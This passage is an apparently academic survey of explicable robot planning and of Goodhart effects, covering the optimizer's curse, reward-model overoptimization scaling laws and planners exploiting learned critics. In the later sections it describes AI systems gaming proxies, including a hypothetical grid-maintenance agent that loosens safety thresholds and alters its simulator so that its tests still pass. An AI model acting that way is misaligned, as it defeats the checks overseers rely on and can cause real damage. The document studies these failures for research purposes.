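Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, represented the observer's expectations as a second model of the robot. For a simulated self-driving car, they asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how the car should behave. They left out two questions that divided opinion and built the majority's answers to the other six into the model. A planner using this second model produces the plans people would expect, and the researchers compared the car's own plans with these in three ways.

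*Action distance* compares the sets of actions A and B in the two plans:

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*Causal link distance* applies the same formula to causal links, in which one action brings about a condition that the next one needs. *State sequence distance* compares the two plans step by step, applies the formula to the facts true at each step, and averages the results. If one plan is longer, its extra steps count as completely different.

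A lane change shows why one distance isn't enough. In this model, a car changes lanes in three small moves. In the explicable plan the car signals before the moves, and in an inexplicable plan it signals after them. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is zero. If we describe each state only by the car's position and its signal, the two plans' states have nothing in common after each of the first three steps and are identical after the fourth, so the state sequence distance is 0.75.

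The plan uses the same four actions and improves only because the car signals before it moves. The improvement is real, since all 20 drivers wanted a signal before a lane change, but adjusting the signal is also about the easiest way to raise a predicted score. Signaling first would also raise the score of a plan in which the car cuts in just ahead of a truck, unless the model represents the gap between them.

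Kulkarni and colleagues had people mark every action in a set of plans as explicable or not. They then trained a *random forest*, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict each plan's score, the share of its actions marked explicable, from the three distances. They report an R², the share of the variation in scores that the model accounts for, of 0.90 for the car and 0.75 for a second task, in which a robot delivers drinks and electronic devices. The R² values for a linear model were 0.54 and 0.31.

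They describe these figures as goodness of fit and mention no held-out plans. A random forest can fit its training data very closely, so an R² of 0.90 on that data would not be remarkable. The car data consisted of 159 ratings of 40 plans, about four per plan, so even a random split of the ratings would have put most plans in both halves. The figures therefore give little indication of how well the model predicts scores for new plans that a search finds.

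The search, called *reconciliation search*, must handle scores that can fall as well as rise as a plan grows. For example, a car that turns left, parks and then switches on its turn signal has a perfect score until the last action. Another partial plan with a lower score at that point might finish with a higher one, so the planner can't stop at its first solution. It always extends the partial plan with the best predicted score, and after each solution it continues until it has found every loop-free plan within a cost limit or run out of states. In effect, the planner maximizes predicted plausibility and uses cost only as a limit.

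In the car domain, ten people scored the explicable plan higher than the lowest-cost plan on all 13 test problems. On six of these, the two plans had the same cost, so an ordinary planner could have produced the explicable one but would not have favored it. On the delivery task, nine people also scored the explicable plans higher across eight problems.

The delivery plans that minimized the robot's cost function put a cup and an electronic device on the same tray, where the cup could tip over. The explicable plans used separate trips for the two items. Here the observers knew about a risk that the cost function omitted, whereas in the tower study the robot knew something that the observers didn't. In both cases, the objective moves the robot toward people's expectations, whether their information is better or worse than the robot's.

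### Explicable policies

Those planners assume that every action has a certain outcome. In 2022, Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where outcomes are uncertain and the result is a trained policy. Writing τ for a trajectory, or one complete course of states and actions, the policy maximizes

$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda \cdot D_{KL}\big(p_{robot}(\tau) \,\|\, p_{human}(\tau)\big)$$

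where *p_human* is the probability that the observer gives each trajectory, and λ has the role of α. This has the same form as the KL penalty in language-model training, but there the reference is a frozen policy that researchers can sample from. Here the reference is in the observer's head, and the system has to learn it.

Gong and Zhang showed that learning one number for each step is enough. This number is the log-probability that the observer gives to the action and its outcome, or surprisal with the sign reversed. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit it to people's answers about which of two clips was more expected, whereas Christiano and colleagues had asked which was better.

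The KL divergence also contains entropy terms, which reward unpredictability and solve a problem from the previous section. There, a robot that minimized total surprisal took a predictable detour through a corridor, which scored 2.9, rather than cross an open floor, which scored 7.0. If the robot crosses the floor by choosing at random between the two equally good moves at each step, as the observer expects, the entropy cancels nearly all the surprisal. Crossing the floor then has a divergence of about 0.1, while the detour stays at 2.9.

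One of these terms rewards randomness in the environment. When the observer's probabilities are exact, the surprisal of random outcomes always cancels or exceeds this bonus. That is not guaranteed when a trained and rescaled model replaces those probabilities, so a robot could in principle gain by going wherever outcomes are noisy. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the term draws the robot toward random regions but see this as useful, because the robot's choices matter less there and a mismatch with expectations is less likely to show.

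In simulated navigation tests with artificial observers, the method followed the observer's expectations unless doing so lost too much reward. In two of the four tests, the observer wrongly believed that the robot would slip on ice and could easily handle sand. The robot crossed the sand when this meant some loss of reward, but took the ice when it tended to get stuck in the sand. In the version with difficult sand, a policy trained only on the observer's comparisons earned an average reward of −51, compared with 97 for the explicable policy. But Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand, between 2.0 and 2.8, to bring out these differences.

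Gong and Zhang also ran a driving study on a simulated sleety day, in which the car ahead slows down abruptly. Twelve of 14 participants expected the brakes to work well, even though the road was slippery. A policy trained on rewards alone changed lanes at once. A policy trained only on people's comparisons braked and stayed in its lane, which brought it dangerously close to the car ahead. The explicable policy, which combined both objectives, braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants rated the three policies on a scale of 1 to 10, and the averages were 5.0, 5.9 and 7.6, in that order. People rated the policy optimized only for expected behavior lower than the explicable one, which fits the idea that putting too much weight on a predictor is counterproductive. The evidence is weak, though, because the standard deviations were above 2 and the only reported significance test,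 with a p-value of 0.037, compares all three groups at once.

Related research has mostly gone in other directions. *Active Explicable Planning for Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) models how people's expectations can change as they watch, aiming to find more efficient plans that are just as explicable. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang) points out that explicable behavior can be unsafe, and *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) brings safety into the learning method. Other researchers have the robot explain an unexpected plan. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a robot gives an explanation whenever its next action is not among those people expect to follow the current one. Predicted surprise triggers an explanation but doesn't change the plan, so a wrong prediction results only in a missing or unnecessary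 explanation, and planning does not favor actions that exploit prediction errors. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) also treats explanation as a complement to behavior that people expect. The opening session of *HAXP* (2026), an ICAPS workshop on human-aware planning, included papers on explanations and one on measuring the distance between plans.

### Searching for surprise

A search can also look for high predicted surprise, which is useful when the aim is discovery. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. The language model GPT-4o proposes hypotheses about the data, writes and runs code to test them, and uses the results to propose more.

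The measure is a form of Bayesian surprise with the language model as the observer. The system asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, then asks again after showing it the test results. Suppose the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 before seeing the results and 0 times out of 10 afterwards. Starting from a uniform prior, its average belief is 9/12, or 0.75, before the test. All 20 answers together give 9/22, or 0.41. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the result counts as a surprise. The search counts all surprises equally, so making one more extreme does not improve its score.

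The system explores by *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which each new hypothesis grows out of earlier ones. To decide which branch to extend, it calculates for each one

$$\frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \log N_{parent}}{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of visits to the branch and *N_parent* the number of visits to the hypothesis above it. Take one branch with 8 surprises in 20 visits and another with 1 in 5, under a parent with 25. With C = 1, the scores are 0.97 and 1.33, and the search tries the neglected branch. With C = 0.2, they are 0.51 and 0.43, and it stays with the productive one. Over 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses allowed on each, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than the alternatives.

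To test whether the results also surprised people, Agarwal and colleagues showed more than 500 hypotheses to people with graduate degrees in science or engineering, and three people judged each one. These judges found 67% of the system's surprises surprising too, with a confidence interval of 63% to 71%. When the researchers kept the tree search but scored hypotheses by asking the model directly whether it was surprised, the figure dropped to 11%. Asking the model whether a hypothesis was interesting gave 15%, and asking whether it was useful gave 21%. Agreement with people therefore depended heavily on how the researchers derived a score from the same language model. Opus 5's direct ratings of generated text, described earlier, agreed with people much better than these direct answers did, but that model is newer and no search had selected the passages for high ratings.

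A search for surprise can also succeed by running a faulty experiment. Agarwal and colleagues had two people check 175 experiments on one dataset, and about 98% were valid and correctly implemented, so on that dataset, at least, bugs produced few of the surprises.

The 67% does not carry over to planners that avoid surprise, because they exploit a different kind of error. Searching for high predicted surprise turns up the predictor's false alarms, such as findings that a language model rates as surprising but any specialist would have expected, while searching for low predicted surprise turns up its misses, such as behavior that the model rates as ordinary but people find alarming. A predictor can make few errors of one kind and many of the other. Misses can also be harder to correct, since a scientist can discard a dull finding, but the person who gave the robot its order may learn of a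 miss only after the freezer has thawed.

### More search against the same score

The user studies by Zhang and colleagues and Kulkarni and colleagues covered 29 problems in total. For each problem, people judged the cost-optimal plan and the plan that the explicable planner returned. The results are good evidence that a modest amount of search against a learned score produces plans that people understand better. They can't show whether ten times as much search would help further or do harm, because that would require testing at least a third amount of search.

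There was also little for a search to exploit. The towers had three to five blocks, and the car could do little more than speed up, slow down, signal, edge sideways and wait at a stop sign. The rover's world was larger, with about 10^20 states, but its planner discarded most alternatives as it went, and a rule replaced human judges. Reconciliation search would have allowed a harder test, because it produced a series of plans with rising predicted scores for each of the 13 car problems. Kulkarni and colleagues plotted the first eight. If people had rated all of them, their ratings would have given a curve of real against predicted plausibility.

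In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa ran an experiment of that kind, though with a hand-written observer model and for a different quality, legibility. Legible motion lets an observer work out early which goal the robot is heading for. Their model assumes that people expect efficient paths and infer the goal by Bayes' rule. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the true goal over the course of the motion, with early moments counting more. The robot raises this score by exaggerating its motion, for example by swinging wide to the right when it is reaching for the object on the right. They proved that in some cases an optimizer with no limit will make the path ever more extreme.

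They therefore capped how inefficient the path could be and tested seven settings, from the direct path to a cap of 320. Each of 297 people watched a dot follow one of these paths toward one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt sure which it was. Legibility, measured by correct and early answers, rose up to a cap of 40 and then leveled off. The researchers had predicted that it would eventually fall, but it didn't fall significantly even at 320. At that setting, though, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, so the researchers showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked for their judgment. Confidence was higher at 40 than at either extreme. At 320, people were also much more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal. The model included only those two goals, so its score kept rising even as people began to consider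 a third possibility.

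## Why selecting for a high score selects for error

The optimizer in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment selected plans with higher scores from the observer model. That is enough to favor plans the model overrates, even without a search for bugs in the model.

### The optimizer's curse

Write a plan's score as

$$U = V + X$$

where *V* is the target, such as the plan's real plausibility, and *X* is the critic's error. This is always possible, because *X* is just whatever remains after subtracting *V* from *U*. A plan can reach a high total through a large *V*, a large *X* or some of both, so a planner that picks the highest total tends to pick a plan with a large error.

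Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved a version of this for decision analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They assumed that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each option's error averages zero. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error is at least as large. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so that option's error averages zero. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever errors sometimes change which option is chosen. The argument does not require errors to be independent or follow a particular distribution.

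In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates follow a standard normal distribution. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty such options, it would average about 2.04. The effect is weaker when the true values differ. If they are one standard deviation of the error apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average (Smith and Winkler 2007, correcting the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a faulty simulation). The problem is therefore greatest for a planner that compares many nearly equivalent plans.

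A disappointing choice can still be the best one available. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is in the overoptimistic estimate, not in the decision. Suppose that real plausibility and the predictor's error are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution over the robot's candidate plans. The scores, which are the sum of the two, then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.58. Real plausibility and error have the same spread, so each contributes half of that, 2.29. A planner that could measure real plausibility directly would average 3.24, but 2.29 is still far better than the average of zero for a random plan.

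Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal distributions with a mean of zero:

$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{Var(V)}{Var(V) + Var(X)}$$

If the error's standard deviation doubles to 2, the target's share of the score falls to a fifth. The best of 1,000 plans then has an average score of 7.25 and an average target of 1.45, so the noisier predictor produces higher winning scores but worse plans. Under this formula, the average target still rises with the score. Independent normal errors therefore can't explain why Gao and colleagues found, in experiments with reward models, that the target eventually falls as the score rises.

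### Heavy tails

If the error is independent of the target, best-of-n sampling never does worse on average than picking a plan at random, because raising a plan's *V* while leaving its *X* alone can only improve its chance of being selected. Independent errors can still eliminate nearly all of the gain from selection.

This happens when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. For example, suppose the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1, and the target is standard normal. The average target is about 0.31 among plans that score 10, but only about 0.08 among plans that score 40. A score of 40 is much more likely to come from a very large error than from an extremely good plan, and this difference in likelihood grows with the score.

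In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a planner that accepts only scores above a threshold, with error that is independent of the target. They prove that as the threshold rises, the average target value approaches that of a random plan if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the average instead grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the error's tail is decisive. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

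A KL penalty may do little to prevent this. In the example above, the starting policy makes an error larger than 1,000 once in a million outputs. A policy that makes such errors 1% of the time raises the average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the starting policy. A policy that makes errors above 100,000 once in ten thousand outputs raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0013 nats. If the score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 nats could raise the average by at most 0.41. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy tails the average score can grow arbitrarily large while the divergence approaches zero.

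Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random strings looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores also looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but were ambiguous on random strings. A direct search for strings with extreme scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.026. Light tails in the scores suggest light tails in the errors but don't prove it, and they think that real errors are probably not independent of the target.

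Heavy tails are probably a smaller concern for surprise predictors. A predicted plausibility between 0 and 1 has no extreme values, and a planner that minimizes surprisal can't push it below zero, although Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded. Even when the score is bounded, bad plans can still receive scores at the top of the range.

### Errors that depend on the plan

Selection does worse than chance only if the plans that the critic overrates are disproportionately bad. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways optimizing a proxy can go wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect of plain noise *regressional* Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

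In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for a high score leads to unusual cases, where the proxy and the target are related differently than in ordinary ones. This can happen because the model was too simple. For example, a surprise predictor trained on robots moving at ordinary speeds may learn that slower movement looks more sensible, and a planner could then have the robot take an hour to reach the light switch. It can also happen because different rules apply in the new region, as with wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.

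*Causal* Goodhart results from changing a sign of quality without changing the quality. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. If robots in the training data announced their actions mainly when those actions were harmless, a planner could raise the score of a harmful plan by adding an announcement. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different goals, such as a vendor who tunes a robot's routines to score well on the buyer's predictor. These failures often occur together.

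A small example shows how rare errors of this kind can reverse the effect of search. Suppose one plan in a thousand resembles throwing the main breaker. The predictor scores each of these plans at 5, while people would score them at −5. It scores all other plans exactly right, and their values follow a standard normal distribution. The table compares this predictor with the earlier noisy one, whose errors are normal and independent.

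| Candidates | Noisy predictor: score | Noisy predictor: target | Rarely wrong predictor: score | Rarely wrong predictor: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.75 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.35 | −1.97 |

With the rarely wrong predictor, the target peaks at about 1.9 when there are around 50 candidates. At 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a breaker plan, and if there is one, the planner nearly always picks it. On random plans, this predictor's scores correlate with the target at 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the noisy predictor. Choosing between the two by accuracy on held-out plans would therefore favor the one that fails under heavy search.

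*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar result for choosing a treatment from past data. In its construction, the model has a small average error, past treatments were assigned at random, and the analysts use separate samples for fitting and evaluation. The treatment that looks best can still have a large predicted benefit and no real benefit, because it lies where there was little data.

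### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurement of this effect in reward models. Asking people to judge the output at every level of optimization would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label which answer was better in 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

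They expressed their results in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root makes *d* behave like a distance. Shifting a standard normal distribution by *m*, for instance, takes *m*²/2 nats, so twice the shift gives twice the *d*. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{bon} - \beta_{bon}\, d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and

$$R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{RL} - \beta_{RL} \log d)$$

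for reinforcement learning. In each formula, α sets how fast the gain rises at first and β how strongly it bends downward. The researchers fit both to the data. They note that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

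The gain falls to zero at *d* = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. Since *d* is a square root, reaching that point takes four times as many nats as reaching the peak. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 148 candidates. The gain there is 1.0. It is still 0.66 at 60,000 candidates and reaches zero at about 24 million. Best-of-n sampling can therefore pass its peak fairly easily, but it takes an enormous number of candidates to lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

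These curves are averages over many questions, and the curves for individual questions are much less regular. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, and its proxy score was 0.90 but its gold score was −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's.

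Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started from better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

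Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They link regressional Goodhart to α, because noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start. This division is an interpretation, since the experiments didn't isolate the two causes. It leads to the prediction that if researchers retrain the proxy on fresh labels *k* times along the way, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement-learning gain increases by β*d* log *k*. Under these assumptions, ten rounds would add 2.3β*d*, but the losses from noise would remain.

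The gold model is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, and it may share errors with them that people would notice. The experiments also leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. It is reasonable to infer that real plausibility rises and then falls in a similar way for surprise predictors, but the values of α and β do not apply to them.

### What more comparisons can buy

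Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model and then tested it. In their model, there is a fixed set of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward. Each prompt makes a random subset of the responses usable. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

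$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and *K* is the KL budget in nats. *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of all responses that are usable for a given prompt. For a surprise predictor, the responses would be plans and the prompts would be situations.

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the budget. A policy chosen independently of the rewards gains nothing on average, and a standard inequality implies that moving *K* nats away from it can gain at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for any positive number *t*. This bound is lowest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

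The other limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which 2*pM* are usable on average. The comparisons contain no information about responses outside this set, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of about 2*pM* normal draws, and the same calculation with log(1 + 2*pM*) in place of *K* gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)). This limit holds for any way of turning the comparisons into a proxy, so a better training method cannot raise it.

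In the table, σ = 1 and *p* = 0.01. The last column gives the number of candidates at which best-of-n sampling uses log(1 + 2*pM*) nats, which makes the two limits equal.

| Comparisons | log(1 + 2*pM*) | Highest possible gain | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.30 | 3.26 | 545 |
| 100,000 | 7.60 | 3.90 | 5,440 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.90 | 4.45 | 54,400 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by 0.64, or 20%. The next tenfold increase raises it by 0.55, or 14%. With ten times more comparisons, it is also worth searching about ten times more candidates, but searching beyond that does not raise the limit further.

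Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable set of comparisons comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit when *K* and *p*√*M* are large. Their design compares every pair within a small group of responses, which reveals the ranking of the whole group. The formula levels off and never falls, so it does not predict overoptimization. It limits how high the peak can be, but a badly fitted proxy can still do much worse.

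The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then tried best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in √(log *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M*, and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The returns from more comparisons clearly diminish fast, but for this proxy the fits are too close to choose between √(log *M*) and log *M*. For the two larger proxies, √(log *M*) fit significantly better when the labels contained no noise. As in the 2022 experiments, no people judged the results.

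### Very large outcome spaces

A capable planner can bring about outcomes that no one has thought to ask people about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much a designer would have to communicate to make such a planner safe. Their planner knows its environment perfectly and picks whatever scores highest on a fixed proxy. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

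In the simplest case they analyze, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only a fraction *p_safe* of outcomes are safe. The environment determines which outcomes the planner can reach, and each outcome is reachable with probability *p_att*. The designer doesn't know in advance which ones will be reachable. For the planner to end up safe with probability *q*, the proxy must contain at least

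$$\frac{1}{p_{att}} \cdot D_{KL}\big(Bern(q) \,\|\, Bern(p_{safe})\big)$$

bits of information about what people want, where Bern(*q*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. The divergence is roughly the information needed to make the planner safe in one situation. Dividing by *p_att* multiplies it by the number of situations that the proxy has to cover, since a different set of outcomes may be reachable in each.

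Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, the designer wants safety at least half the time, and each outcome is reachable in one environment out of a million. The divergence is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. If each outcome were reachable in only one environment out of a billion, the designer would need at least 4 billion.

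In these models, a random policy is fairly safe because causing a catastrophe takes competence. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software of an electric grid. The agent scores highly when there are few outages and simulation tests pass. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could reduce them by loosening the safety thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

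The argument is weakest on generalization. The theorem assumes that information about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas a learned critic is useful because people's verdict on one broken bulb is also evidence about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes, with no generalization between groups. They argue that just as much information is needed if all the outcomes in a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That may hold for some groups, but a broad rule such as "don't break things" covers outcomes that are reachable in very different situations. The theorem shows that the amount of information needed can be enormous, but not that it is for any actual critic. It also applies less directly to a surprise predictor that scores each action, as explicability does, than to one that scores only the final state.

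Limited optimization works better. Marklund and colleagues proved that even when the proxy can contain only a little information, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure give a better average result than the best policy chosen without any information. Their proof requires that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. The result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, agrees with the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves.

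### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler's original paper on the optimizer's curse recommends a remedy that is standard in statistics. Before choosing, the planner combines each score with a prior, a probability distribution for the target before the score is known, and ranks the plans by the resulting averages. This is called *shrinkage* because it pulls extreme scores toward the prior average. In the example with equal normal distributions, it halves every score, so 4.58 becomes 2.29, which is what the planner gets on average.

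Halving every score corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the robot carries out the same plan. The choice changes only when some scores are less reliable than others. A comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is accurate to within a coin. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so the box with the reliable label is the better choice. Similarly, if a surprise predictor is less reliable about unusual plans, shrinkage lowers their scores more and can rank the light switch above the breaker.

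With the right prior and error distribution, the remedy fully corrects the average result. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves that Bayesian estimates need no further correction for selection when the selection applies jointly to the true effects and their estimates, though it calls a well-calibrated prior vital. Aouad and colleagues use such a proxy to show how close one can get to their limit. The proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so the expected proxy score of the response the policy picks equals its expected true reward.

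*Embedded Agency* (2019) says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Abram Demski had made the same claim but withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* The Bayesian guarantee against this error assumes that the prior is correct, or at least includes a true hypothesis. Otherwise, the estimates can stay biased even after many observations. Checking past predictions against results helps with ordinary noise, because the planner can correct the kinds of scores that have often turned out too high. It does not help with extreme scores the planner has rarely seen.

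Demski also doubts that spreading belief over several possible targets makes heavy optimization safe. Suppose a planner gives 60% weight to a target on which throwing the breaker is worth +1 and 40% to one on which it is worth −1. The average is +0.2, so the planner throws the breaker if every other plan averages less, even if the second target is the true one. A commenter on the essay replied that people's real values involve steep losses when something important is missing. If the second target puts the breaker at −10, the average becomes −3.4, and the planner avoids it. Demski agreed that such information helps but was not sure that it solves the problem. The designer would also need to know which losses are steep.

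The predictor that was wrong about one plan in a thousand shows how much a planner's choice depends on its prior. Correctly scored plans come within 0.1 of a score of 5 only about three times in ten million. If the prior includes the true frequency of breaker plans and their score of 5, the planner will calculate a 99.97% probability that a plan with that score is bad. It will then choose the best of the rest, which averages 3.24 with 1,000 candidates. If the prior instead puts the frequency of breaker plans at one in a billion, the calculated probability is only 0.3%, and the planner will choose the breaker plan.

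The designer would have little relevant data for setting this prior. The *AISC team report* on optimization and Goodhart's law points out that the best-scoring actions usually lie away from the region where designers have much data about true value, so the planner has to rely heavily on prior assumptions about the proxy's reliability. Even if people labeled a random sample of 1,000 plans, there would be a 37% chance that the sample contained no breaker plan.

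## How planners exploit learned critics

With the noisy predictor from the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans had an average score of 4.58, and half of that was random error. A second predictor with equally large but independent errors would score the same plan at 2.29 on average. A second predictor might not help with the one that overrated breaker plans. If that predictor overrated them because its training data contained only harmless switches, another trained on similar data would probably overrate them too, and both would do so again in the next building.

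*Exploitation* means getting a high proxy score through a specific, repeatable error in the critic. The planner can find such an error again, and it often raises scores on new tasks too. Random noise may raise one plan's score, but it gives the planner no advantage on the next task.

A planner can exploit a learned critic without any intent to do so. The room-darkening robot exploited its predictor by choosing the smallest number in a column. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, often by meeting an objective as written but not its purpose. It mostly leaves out experiments designed to provoke bad behavior, so in nearly all the cases the researchers were working on something else. The collection shows that ordinary optimization is enough to produce exploitation, though it can't show how often this happens.

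### Sampling, gradients and trained policies

To exploit a critic, a search only has to reach an input where the critic is wrong. Plain best-of-n sampling can only find errors on plans that the generator already produces. But many planners sample in rounds, moving the generator toward the highest-scoring plans each time, and can reach plans that the original generator would almost never have produced.

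Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a planner of this kind, the cross-entropy method. It used a learned *world model*, a network that predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions. The planner scored each sequence by the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal, so human judgment played no part. In each of 30 rounds, it sampled 300 sequences and based the next round on the best 30. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round on 148 problems in which an agent had to get through a door into another room. After 11 rounds, 56% of the plans reached the goal. This fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking during the search. The planner had solved 122 problems at some point in the first 30 rounds, but its plan after round 30 failed on 64 of them.

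Tian and colleagues traced these failures to a mistake in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the video frames but only one in the recorded positions. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, but the model underestimated how far actions would carry the agent, so the search settled on actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions cut the share of solved problems that the final plan lost from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the uncorrected positions barely helped. This is unusually clear evidence that the planner was exploiting one repeatable error. But long searches don't always end this way. In six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan lost at most 8% of the solved problems.

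A critic used as a heuristic can also do damage by underrating good plans. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used learned verifiers to score partial solutions to math problems and continued only the highest-scoring ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct. Search guided by one type of verifier solved over 20 percentage points more grade-school problems than unguided sampling when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points fewer when each produced 32. In at least 77% of the failures they examined for another type of verifier, the search had produced a workable partial solution and discarded it. The gap was largest on hard and unfamiliar problems, where a good heuristic would be most useful.

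If the critic is a neural network and the planner has access to its internals, the planner can calculate which small change to the plan raises the score fastest. *Gradient ascent* repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla \hat{f}(x_t)$$

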